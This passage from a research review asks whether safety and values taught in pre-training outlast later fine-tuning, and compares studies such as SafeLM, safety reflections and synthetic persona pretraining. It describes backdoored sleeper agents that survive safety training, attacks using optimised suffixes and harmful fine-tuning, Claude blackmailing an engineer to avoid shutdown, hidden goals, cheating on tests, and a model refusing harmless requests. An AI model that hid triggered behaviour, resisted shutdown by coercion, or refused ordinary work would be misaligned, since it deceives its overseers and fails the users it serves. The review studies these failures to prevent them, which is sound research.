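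Nadaf tested the idea by intervening in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Four unrelated subjects shared a small set of internal directions that separated a reckless speaker from a careful one and existed before the harmful fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during that fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The model had already been through post-training, so this doesn't prove that the directions came from pre-training. In Nadaf's runs with insecure code, the versions with an innocent explanation caused at least as much misalignment as those without one, so Betley and colleagues' control may not work in every model.

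### Do bad habits last longer than good ones?

The results so far suggest that fine-tuning can weaken safe behaviour more easily than it can instil it. A hundred harmless examples can undo refusal, while a few thousand bad ones on a single subject can cause misconduct well beyond that subject. One explanation is that both effects depend on what the model learned in pre-training. The base model complies with most harmful requests, so refusal training has to overcome a strong default. Web text also contains many villains, and a little fine-tuning can lead the model to act like one. Ji and colleagues' idea of elasticity, that models drift back towards their pre-training, also implies that refusal will be less robust than misconduct.

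But the comparison mixes two of the tests of shallowness. Emergent misalignment carries over widely to new situations, while refusal survives further training poorly. In tests of whether emergent misalignment survives further training, it did no better than refusal. Wang and colleagues removed it from a model trained on insecure code by training the model further on 200 harmless examples.

That repair may be less dependable than it looks. Rao and colleagues trained the same Qwen model that Nadaf used on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. About 40 good examples seemed to realign it, and the second round of bad advice then had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the quick realignment largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

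The best evidence that behaviour learned late in training can last comes from models trained to hide it. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved well until a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the hidden behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, RL and training designed to expose it. The last of these sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. A likely reason the behaviour survived is that ordinary safety training rarely contains the trigger, so it does little to change the weights that produce the hidden behaviour. Refusal lacks this protection because almost any fine-tuning changes how answers begin.

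Hidden behaviour doesn't always last either. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) finds that ordinary supervised fine-tuning substantially weakened implanted behaviour in software-engineering models, while later RL preserved or strengthened what remained.

Good behaviour may depend on the method of later training in the same way. When Wang and colleagues used RL to reward bad advice, safety-trained models ended up much less misaligned than versions without safety training. Earlier safety training made no meaningful difference when they used supervised fine-tuning instead. They suggest that the starting model matters more in RL because the model learns from its own attempts, and a model that rarely behaves badly gives RL little bad behaviour to reinforce.

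## Do refusals last longer when they are taught during pre-training?

To test whether refusals last longer when they are taught earlier, researchers have to pre-train models from scratch with and without safety material. A few groups have done this with models of 124 million to 4 billion parameters.

### Human preferences in small models

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried an early version of the idea. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens to avoid offensive text, to avoid leaking personal details such as email addresses, and to write Python code that follows the language's style guide. For each aim, an automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training text.

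Conditional training, the best overall of the five methods they compared, put a "good" or "bad" mark in front of each sentence according to its score. The model still learned from the bad sentences, but it also learned which mark went with them. To generate text, the researchers prompted the model with the "good" mark. Its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained in the ordinary way. Discarding low-scoring documents also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it damaged general ability more than any other method.

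Korbak and colleagues also trained models in the ordinary way at first and used the scores only for the last half or the last tenth of training. Models that had feedback throughout produced 0.0013 personal details per character, compared with 0.0018 for those with feedback in the last half and 0.0023 for those with feedback in the last tenth. They call feedback throughout two to three times as effective as feedback in the last tenth, though these rates give a ratio of about 1.8. When another language model wrote prompts designed to draw out personal details, the model with feedback throughout took ten rounds of attack to do as badly as a fine-tuned model did after one.

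The models that got feedback throughout training got it on two or ten times as many tokens, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. Korbak and colleagues also didn't train the models on something unrelated and then measure their behaviour again. Their results show that more feedback gives better behaviour, but not that the effects of early feedback last longer.

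### Building safety into the training text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether refusals lasted. They trained SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on 600 billion tokens of text that they had scored, rewritten and tagged for safety.

The researchers began by scoring web documents for harm from 0 to 5. Two classifiers rated each document, and the researchers kept the higher score because they preferred false alarms to missed harm. They rejected some candidate classifiers for overrating harm. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

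Next, a language model rewrote the documents with scores of 1 to 3 so that they explained the harm in context. For example, it turned a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent tells a child what happened and why it was wrong. The rewrites used 12 formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures, and totaled about 100 billion tokens.

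The researchers turned the worst documents, those scored 4 or 5, into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines, explains why and sometimes offers an alternative. They then turned these dialogues into educational articles, which they call moral education. The articles come closer to teaching values than to teaching refusals.

Finally, they inserted a special marker at random points in harmful text, amounting to 5% of its length. The marker never appeared in safe text, so the model learned to predict it near harmful content. A method called SafeBeam uses these predictions when the model writes. It keeps several possible continuations and checks how likely the marker is to come next in each. Suppose the chances are 1%, 2%, 10% and 30% for four continuations. SafeBeam drops the last two, even if they read more naturally, and chooses the most probable of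 the rest.

Before any post-training, the standard model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-trained model, SafeLM, completed 11%. All the models then had the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals, and their attack success rates fell to nearly zero. The difference reappeared after fine-tuning on school mathematics, with attacks succeeding 38.8% of the time on the standard model and 8.3% on SafeLM. A test straight after post-training would not have shown this difference, as in the music experiment by Feng, Ghosal and colleagues.

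Maini and colleagues also added the ingredients one at a time, without the markers:

| Pre-training text | Attack success after mathematics fine-tuning | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8 | 42.8 |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6 | 43.5 |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1 | Not reported |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0 | 42.9 |

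Moral education lowered attack success by 5.1 points, the smallest gain of the three, although the researchers credit it with the largest. Refusal dialogues lowered it by 8.5 points and rewritten documents by 10.2. The rest of the fall, from 20.0% to 8.3%, depended on the markers. When the researchers added the markers only during instruction tuning, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time after the mathematics training.

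The standard model never saw the rewritten documents, dialogues or articles, and markers in pre-training covered far more text than markers in instruction tuning could. As in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, the early group had much more of the relevant data. The experiment is good evidence that a very large amount of safety text in pre-training makes refusals more durable than a normal amount of safety fine-tuning does. It can't show that 100 billion tokens of the same text would help less if added after pre-training.

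### The cost in refused requests

A model can become safer by refusing too much. Maini and colleagues tested 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and found no loss of helpfulness, although they acknowledge in their introduction a modest drawback from excessive refusals. A later test in *Beyond Safe Data* was less favourable. Li and colleagues found that SafeLM complied with 88.7% of 300 everyday requests, compared with 93.7% for their own standard model with safety fine-tuning. The requests SafeLM refused included an advertisement for nappies and a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style, a style it described as culturally inappropriate.

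SafeLM scored 13.1% on a test of following precise instructions, and the standard model scored 27.4%. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to excessive refusals, but the two models were also fine-tuned on different data, which could account for part of it. SafeLM scored higher on general knowledge and common sense (51.7% against 47.6%), probably because it had six times as much pre-training.

In Maini and colleagues' own comparison, which kept the rest of the training the same, the safety data did not lower scores on standard benchmarks. But the models scored only 27% to 29% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, so that test could hardly have detected a loss of knowledge.

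### When to start

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, the same group (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied when the interventions started. They again trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Each model read only documents scored 0 until its starting point, which was 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of the way through pre-training. After that, it read the mixture with rewritten documents, refusals and, in one set of runs, markers. The model with the 100% starting point therefore read only safe text. All the models then had the same instruction tuning, followed by fine-tuning on mathematics.

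These starting points gave the lowest attack success rates:

| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | 20% | 0% |
| Attacks with an optimised suffix | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

For the last row, a program searched for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, would make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure".

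With ordinary decoding, the method most developers use, starting at 0% didn't give the best result on any test, which suggests that refusals don't always last longer the earlier a model learns them. The results after mathematics fine-tuning still favour a fairly early start, since models that started at 0% or 20% did better than those that started later. Models that started at 60% did well until that fine-tuning, as expected if they had learned refusals less deeply.

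The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe, which matches the earlier experiment, where filtering alone raised attack success from 38.8% to 43.8%. A model trained without any text about harm may not learn to recognise harmful requests. Filtering may still be worthwhile for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, but that is different from teaching the model to refuse to use what it knows.

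Models that started safety training earlier also saw more safety data. The model that started at 0% trained on the safety mixture for all 600 billion tokens, the one that started at 20% for 480 billion, and the one that started at 60% for 240 billion. The earliest-starting model might therefore have done well with SafeBeam because it had more practice with the markers. It is more surprising that it did worse than a later-starting model under ordinary decoding, since it had both more safety data and an earlier start. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must matter beyond quantity, because more safety data did not consistently produce a safer model.

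That argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because training on more of the mixture could itself do harm. The markers sit in raw harmful text, so a model that starts earlier also reads more of that text, and ordinary decoding does nothing to steer the model away from it. Sam and colleagues suggest instead that safety data may interfere with learning the basics of language, so the model picks up crude rules. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving every model the same total amount of safety data, with a larger share of the mix for models that start later, as Huang and colleagues did with reasoning data.

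Chance could also explain some of the differences. The error bars for ordinary decoding come from five repeats that resampled the answers without repeating the pre-training, so they don't show how much the results would vary between pre-training runs. Each pre-training run took 32 H100 chips for six to seven days, or about 5,000 chip-hours.

General ability varied little. Average accuracy across seven benchmarks was 37.2% for the model with the earliest start, 36.7% and 35.6% for the next two, and 36.1% for the model trained on safe text alone. The largest difference was in trivia, where the model with the earliest start scored 12.7% and the one trained on safe text alone scored 6.0%, probably because the rewritten documents preserved facts that filtering removed. Models that started at 0% or 20% refused slightly fewer harmless requests with ordinary decoding and slightly more with SafeBeam,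 though with SafeBeam the answers they did give were more helpful.

### Regular safety reflections

Li and colleagues propose that safe text also isn't enough because a model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. They tested this in an invented world of drugs and their effects. A model was allowed to say that drug B causes heart failure, since patients need to know about side effects, but it was supposed to refuse to name a drug that causes heart failure. They pre-trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of such statements.

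Even after every statement of the forbidden kind was filtered out, the model still answered the forbidden questions. When the researchers supplied the first word of an answer, it gave the harmful information 30.6% of the time, and 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. The model had learned to reverse the permitted statements. Removing every mention of a harmful effect cut both rates to nearly zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Rewriting the forbidden statements as warnings worked worse than filtering them out, with rates of 43.0% and 62.0%. The rewriting result is weak evidence about SafeLM, which used many styles of rewriting as well as refusals.

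Their own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, inserts a short judgement after about every 100 words of pre-training text. A small classifier labels the preceding passage as safe, or as unsafe with a category such as violence. An unsafe label ends the document, so the model learns to stop when it detects harm. Each reflection covers text the model has just read or written, whereas SafeLM's markers appear at random points and may come before the harmful content they are meant to flag. In the invented world, reflections cut the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2% and left accuracy at 75.0%.

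For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues pre-trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned them on conversations. They added reflections to pre-training, post-training, both or neither. The figures are the percentages of harmful requests with which the models complied under attack:

| Reflections in | Harmful opening supplied | Optimised suffix, first set of requests | Optimised suffix, second set |
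|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2 | 21.2 | 35.7 |
| Pre-training only | 65.5 | 22.4 | 60.2 |
| Post-training only | 17.7 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Both stages | 7.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

Reflections in pre-training alone gave no protection, because ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to answer in a different format. Most of the benefit came from teaching reflections in post-training, and including them in pre-training added to it. When judging its own answers, the model trained on reflections in both stages caught 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for the model trained on them only in post-training, though slightly more of its alarms were false.

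The model trained with reflections in both stages complied with 96.0% of the 300 everyday requests, more than either the standard model or SafeLM. It averaged 46.8% on general benchmarks, slightly below the standard model's 47.6%.

The advantage over post-training alone appeared at every size from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, but the post-trained models' ability to classify harm improved quickly with size. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models might need reflections only in the later part of pre-training. If classification keeps improving with size, early teaching could help large models less than it helped the ones they tested.

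Reflections held up well under further fine-tuning only when the developer controlled the training data and the prompt. Li and colleagues mixed a few dozen of the original fine-tuning examples into the new data and altered the prompt so that every answer began with a reflection. With these protections, the model complied with 0% of harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after deliberately harmful fine-tuning, compared with 20.75% and 79.5% without them. Anyone who downloads a model can leave the protections out, so pre-training did not make these refusals permanent. SafeLM's attack success rate also rose above 75% after harmful fine-tuning, even with some of its original data mixed in.

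### Passing safety on to a finished model

Few developers can afford to pre-train a model again just to improve its refusals. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to copy the benefit into finished models by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's predictions. The teacher was SafeLM, and the main student was SmolLM2, a standard model with the same design and number of parameters.

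The student wrote its own answers to prompts from SafeLM's safety data. At each token, the researchers compared the probabilities that the student and the teacher gave to the possible next tokens, and trained the student to reduce the difference:

loss at one position = Σ p(token) × log(p(token) / q(token))

Here p is the student's probability and q the teacher's. Suppose the student gives "Sure" 90% and "Sorry" 10%, while the teacher gives the reverse. The loss is 0.8 × log 9, or about 1.76, and it falls to zero as the student comes to agree with the teacher. Ordinary instruction data made up the remaining 30% of the training objective, to preserve the student's general ability. All the models in this table also had safety fine-tuning, and the figures are percentages:

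| Model | Attack success before mathematics fine-tuning | After | Average general accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, the teacher | 0.16 | 0.80 | 27.4 |
| SmolLM2, safety fine-tuning only | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.0 |
| SmolLM2, trained on SafeLM's answers | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.5 |
| SmolLM2, corrected by a teacher without safety pre-training | 1.78 | 15.82 | 48.1 |
| SmolLM2, corrected by SafeLM on its own answers | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.2 |

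The attack rates are lower than in Maini and colleagues' experiments, perhaps partly because Shang and colleagues fine-tuned at half the learning rate that Sam and colleagues used.

Refusals lasted longer only when a safety-pretrained teacher corrected the student's own answers. Training on SafeLM's answers probably failed because SafeLM rarely begins a harmful answer, so the student saw few examples of how to stop partway through one. The student's behaviour changed gradually during the training run. After 250 steps, for example, it responded to a request for tools that collect email addresses by apologising and then describing some. After 500 steps, it refused without naming any.

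SafeLM averages 20 points below SmolLM2 on the four general-accuracy benchmarks, probably because of differences in their training other than safety pre-training. Shang and colleagues suggest that safety pre-training may have lowered SafeLM's accuracy, but Maini and colleagues' control model, trained on ordinary web text, averages 27.7% on the same benchmarks, almost exactly SafeLM's score.

Larger models from a different family also benefited, though less. With SafeLM as teacher, attack success after mathematics fine-tuning was 11.6% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 18.7% with safety fine-tuning alone. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 11.9% compared with 16.7%. General accuracy was almost unchanged in the smaller model and rose by 2.4 points in the larger one.

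Distillation is a form of late training, so these results count against the claim that only pre-training can make refusals durable. A finished model became more robust when it was trained on detailed corrections of its own answers. But the corrections had to come from a model that had learned safety in pre-training, and the students never became as robust as their teacher.

The difference was clearest when the later training data contained harmful examples. Shang and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with unsafe questions and answers. When 10% of the data was harmful, the distilled SmolLM2 gave unsafe answers to 51.0% of test questions, compared with 57.4% for the version with safety fine-tuning alone. From 20% upwards, these two models were about equally unsafe. SafeLM gave unsafe answers to 23.2% of test questions when 20% of the data was harmful, and to 40.8% when 40% was.

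## Do values taught during pre-training outlast later training?

A model can learn to refuse harmful requests without behaving well more generally. Developers also want models to be honest, accept being shut down and avoid manipulating people, including in situations that no training example covered. Whether pre-training can instil such values depends partly on how a text predictor comes to behave like an assistant.

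### Many characters, one assistant

Keeping track of a speaker's beliefs, aims and temperament helps a model predict what a politician or a character in a story will say next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many such speakers, or personas, in pre-training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the model treats its users. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes post-training as shifting weight towards the Assistant without removing the other personas.

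This account explains emergent misalignment fairly well. Someone who hides security flaws in a client's code is more likely than most programmers to be malicious, so training on such code makes malicious characters a better fit for the Assistant. It would also explain why the effect usually fades when the user asks for insecure code, since providing it then shows only obedience. Models also borrow from fiction. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They think it very unlikely that post-training had rewarded that goal.

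Some evidence also comes from models' internal activity. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in a model's activity that correspond to four character traits. In Olmo 3, these directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, or about 13 billion tokens, and most could still be used to steer the finished chat model. Post-training, especially preference tuning, suppressed the traits without erasing the directions.

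Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. In one test, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish a user's message that promised a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model usually gave the two about equal odds. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected text that was supposed to be the user's. They also expect that much longer RL could build behaviour that doesn't come from any persona.

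If post-training selects a character by giving the model evidence about it, any text about the Assistant should count as evidence, whenever the model reads it. The account therefore doesn't require values to be taught early. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on descriptions of an assistant called Pangolin that answers in German. The model then answered in German when told to be Pangolin, without having seen an example of such an answer.

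### Documents about AI behaviour

Web text contains many descriptions of AIs that lie, scheme or resist being switched off. Tice and colleagues tested whether training a model on such text makes it behave the same way. Each test question described a scenario and asked the model to choose between two actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the model's own goals.

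For each of the 2,671 questions in the matched group, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose well, and as many in which it chose badly. The documents were written as news articles, research papers, lectures and film plots, and explained why the AI rejected the other option. The researchers added either the documents with good choices or those with bad choices as about 1% of the training text, throughout training or only near the end. They also trained a model on text with most discussion of AI filtered out.

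The table gives the percentage of matched questions on which each 6.9-billion-parameter model chose the misaligned action. All models had the same post-training. The last column gives results with a system prompt that described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Documents about AI | Base model | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, with system prompt |
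|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text only | 45 | 35 | 34 |
| Most AI text filtered out | 31 | 31 | 28 |
| Well-behaved AIs, throughout | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| Well-behaved AIs, mid-training only | 6 | 24 | 14 |
| Well-behaved AIs, extra billion tokens at the end | 1 | 15 | 9 |
| Misbehaving AIs, throughout | 51 | 27 | 21 |
| Misbehaving AIs, mid-training only | 67 | 45 | 42 |
| Misbehaving AIs, extra billion tokens at the end | 74 | 46 | 43 |

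Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Good examples throughout pre-training cut the base model's misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on the 1,503 questions with no matching documents, so the model hadn't just memorised answers. However, these questions had the same form and covered the same kinds of risk as those with matching documents.

Tice and colleagues conclude that adding the documents only in mid-training captures most of the benefit. This holds for the base model and for the post-trained model with the system prompt, where mid-training alone gave about four-fifths of the improvement. Without the prompt, it gave the post-trained model only about half. The extra billion tokens at the end, half of them from documents about AI, worked almost as well as including such documents throughout, with a tenth as much AI material.

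The late gains also wore off faster. Post-training raised the rate of misaligned choices from 1% to 15% in the model with the extra billion tokens, and from 9% to 13% in the model with documents throughout. The wording of the prompts changed between the two stages, so small differences mean little, but the difference between these increases is fairly large. It could be because early learning is more durable or because ten times as much text has a more lasting effect, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

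Surprisingly, the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs throughout pre-training ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. With the system prompt, it made misaligned choices 21% of the time, against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned more about bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But this model's misaligned choices had already started falling early in mid-training, when the share of bad examples in its text had not changed, and they have no explanation for that. They trained each model only once, so some of the difference could be chance. The models trained on the bad examples late ended up worse behaved than the baseline, as expected.

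Ordinary training can reach similar scores without these documents. The released 7-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo 2 chose the misaligned action 8% of the time with the system prompt, and Olmo 3 did so 13% of the time. Their developers used more pre-training and different post-training, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that early documents may help more when post-training is weak. Including the documents throughout pre-training also lowered average accuracy on seven general benchmarks from 49% to 45%, and accuracy on everyday physical reasoning from 66% to 55%.

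### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the approach on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Between pre-training and post-training, the researchers trained it on 340 million tokens of the same documents. One version trained on documents about well-behaved AIs, one on documents about misbehaving AIs, and a third skipped this step. All three then had SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. None had safety training, which could have hidden the documents' effect.

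On the original two-option questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In chat tests, which included opportunities to deceive users or blackmail someone, the two models trained on documents did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. The three were indistinguishable on average in agentic tests, such as coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating.

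OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model without teaching it which side to take. That would help explain why bad examples improved one of the smaller models. That improvement fits less well with the persona account, which predicts that reading about villains should make the Assistant more villainous. The test added the documents only late in training, and the researchers say that starting earlier or using more than 340 million tokens might have worked better.

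### Reflections from the first token

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried to put the desired character into the training text. They began with a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, autonomy and the use of power. A language model then read part of a web document and wrote a short first-person comment on it as a character who holds those values, citing articles by number. These reflections averaged 53 tokens and appeared in about a tenth of the documents, making up 0.55% of the training text.

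About half of the annotated text came from documents that a classifier had rated harmful, and the rest was ordinary. But the classifier was very cautious. When a stronger model checked 975 documents with the worst rating, it agreed on only 2.7% of them and judged 61% to be harmless. Most reflections were therefore about fairly ordinary text, which may matter if the aim is to teach a general outlook.

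The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One had reflections throughout pre-training, one only in the final stage, and one in both. Two control models had none, and one of these also learned nothing from the documents rated harmful.

The early and late models were trained to predict the same tokens. The late model first learned from the documents without reflections. In its final stage, it saw the documents again with the reflections added and was trained to predict only the reflections. This makes the comparison a much fairer test of timing than most, although the late model's final stage took nearly three times as many training steps as the ordinary final stage it replaced.

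All the models then had SFT on 300,000 conversations, with answers written to match the character in the reflections. Minder and colleagues tested them in three ways:

- Constitution questions offered four actions, only one of which followed the constitution. In one question, a town wants more households to compost. The right answer is to share the real figures on waste and let people decide, and the wrong ones include shaming households by comparing them with their neighbours.
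- Moral dilemmas, which the training never targeted, offered two actions. In one, an AI discovers invented results in a life-saving drug trial and must either report them or hide them so that patients keep the drug.
- Harmful requests tested whether the model would comply under several kinds of attack.

The models with early reflections did best on the constitution questions and dilemmas. They ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while all the others put learning and creativity first. Late reflections had little effect on the constitution questions, none on the ranking, and, if anything, a slightly negative effect on the dilemmas.

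The result was different for harmful requests. Every model with reflections resisted attacks better than the controls, and late reflections worked at least as well as early ones. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent practice strengthens refusals. In the start-time experiment by Sam and colleagues, by contrast, refusals held up best after further training when safety data started early, but the models that started early were also trained on more of it.

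The early model's lead over the late one grew with scale on two measures. On the dilemmas, it rose from about 4 percentage points in models with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens to 19 in the larger models. On the hardest constitution questions, it rose from about 7 points to 14, though it stayed about the same on the full set. This is the best evidence so far that small experiments could underestimate the value of early teaching. But it comes from two sizes and one run of each model, and the sizes also differ in design and in the amount of training per parameter, so it can't support a forecast for models a hundred times larger.

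### Attaching the values to the assistant

Minder and colleagues found that fine-tuning has to create the link between the character in the reflections and the assistant that users meet, which they call persona binding. When they fine-tuned on the original answers from public datasets instead of answers written in the character's voice, the early reflections no longer gave their special advantage on the dilemmas. Using the same marker to introduce the assistant in pre-training and fine-tuning made little difference. Early values can therefore go unused if later training teaches a different character.

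One experiment tested whether anything from pre-training carried over on its own by removing every example that cited a particular article from the SFT data, and repeating this for five articles. The early model still cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate on average, and cited four of the five at least sometimes. A control model never cited them, because it had never seen them. So some of what the model learned in pre-training carried over to its role as an assistant. But citing an article is closer to recalling a fact than to acting on a value, and the citation rate fell by nearly four-fifths without the fine-tuning examples.

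Minder and colleagues then removed the refusal direction from the network or changed the marker before the assistant's answers. Either change made every model much easier to attack, and the models with reflections lost the most resistance. The early models kept their lead on the constitution questions and dilemmas. Raising the share of safety examples in SFT from 0% to 60% made the models refuse more reliably but hardly changed their answers on values.

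Further training on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching had similarly split results. Compliance with plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. All the models also did worse on the constitution questions and dilemmas, but those trained with early reflections stayed ahead. Adding 3,000 safety examples from the earlier fine-tuning, 5% of the number of chemistry examples, brought harmful compliance back to about 2% and restored most of the lost performance on values. A developer who controls the later training can therefore protect values with a small amount of extra data. Early teaching matters more when someone else does that training and leaves out the safety examples.

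### What answer probabilities can show

For the constitution questions and dilemmas, Minder and colleagues measured the probability that their models gave to each answer letter instead of asking them to write out a choice. They did this because small models often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. When the four options were in a fixed order, their models also picked the first one about 95% of the time.

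To cancel this bias, they showed each constitution question four times, moving every option through every position, and added up the logarithms of the probabilities:

score of an option = Σ log p(letter shown beside that option)

The option with the highest total counts as the model's choice. Suppose, in a simpler case with two options, the model gives "A" a probability of 95% when the honest option comes first and 90% when the dishonest option comes first. The honest option scores log 0.95 + log 0.10 = −2.35, and the dishonest one scores log 0.05 + log 0.90 = −3.10. The model is scored as preferring honesty, although it would almost always have answered "A", whichever option came first.

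A model's preference among listed options shows how their content influences its choice, and comparing models on the same questions shows how training changed that influence. The preference is weak evidence of what a model would do in a long task where nobody lists the options. OpenAI found that differences on listed options did not carry over to agent tasks.

The scores can also depend on the form of the question. After the chemistry training, the total probability the early model gave to the four answer letters fell from 60% to 13.5%, because it had started to answer in full sentences. When the researchers instead had it complete a sentence such as "The best course of action is option", its score on the constitution questions rose from 40% to about 55%, a change about as large as some of the gaps between the early and late models. They used the new wording for every model in the chemistry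 comparison, so the comparison is fair, but the absolute scores mean little.

The constitution questions may also test general good sense more than this particular constitution. Two strong models that had never seen it chose the right option 94% and 93% of the time. A small model that scores better after reading 51 million moral comments may have learned to understand such situations better, which a larger model would have learned anyway. The dilemmas are a better test of values because they were further from the training text, but they have only two options and depend on probabilities in the same way.

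### Two answers about timing

Tice and colleagues recommend adding documents late because it takes few resources and works nearly as well as adding them earlier, but Minder and colleagues conclude that values have to be present from the start. Their experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Documents about AI | First-person reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
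| Special text, when added throughout | About 5.5 billion tokens | About 2.7 billion tokens |
| Special text, when added late | About 500 million tokens | The same 2.7 billion tokens |
| What it describes | AIs choosing between two actions | A character's response to ordinary web pages |
| Main test | An AI choosing between two actions | Constitution questions, unseen dilemmas and harmful requests |
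| Training afterwards | Ordinary SFT and preference tuning | SFT matched to the character |
| Where late text was enough | Most scenario questions | Harmful requests only |

Scale alone can't account for it. If the benefit of starting early always grew with size and training, it should have been clearest in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The amount of special text doesn't explain it either, because Tice and colleagues' late models were trained on less of it and still did well.

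A more likely explanation is how closely the training text resembled the test. The documents about AI described scenarios very like the test questions, and Tice and colleagues suspect that this resemblance caused much of the effect. Their comparison supports this, since late training on fiction about kind and loyal AIs helped much less. The reflections never mentioned the dilemmas, so a model had to infer from millions of small reactions how the character would act. Even late in training, a model seems able to learn a rule that closely matches the test, but it may need more time and more varied contexts to acquire a general outlook from indirect evidence. No experiment has yet tested this by giving both kinds of text to the same early and late models.

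### Teaching the reasons

The strongest evidence that late training can teach values that carry over comes from Anthropic's work on much larger models. Some Claude models had misbehaved in fictional scenarios that tested how they act as agents. In one scenario, the model learns from company emails that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can use this to blackmail the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to prevent such misbehavior.

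Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations very similar to those in the tests reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Misconduct fell to about 3% when the answers also explained the ethical reasoning behind the choice, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. A much smaller set of 3 million tokens did equally well, although its examples, in which an AI advised a user facing a moral dilemma, looked quite unlike the tests. The step that mattered most was having a model rewrite each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Without that step, misconduct was 19%.

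Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of AIs behaving well, then gave them a little ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Fiction had only a weak effect in the 6.9-billion-parameter models. The difference could come from model size, or from stories that described the character's reasoning and state of mind.

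They think the original misconduct came from gaps in safety training, which let the model fall back on what it had learned about fictional AIs. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This supports the idea that pre-training supplies a model's default behaviour, but the remedies were all applied after pre-training.

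The order of late training seems to matter too. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained finished base models on documents explaining how a model should behave and why, before fine-tuning them on examples. Models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if their documents gave different reasons for the same behaviour. Anthropic reports that training on 41 million tokens of documents before fine-tuning reduced misconduct more than fine-tuning alone, at every fine-tuning set size from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. Similarly, in experiments by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, models used new facts better if they learned the facts before their consequences.

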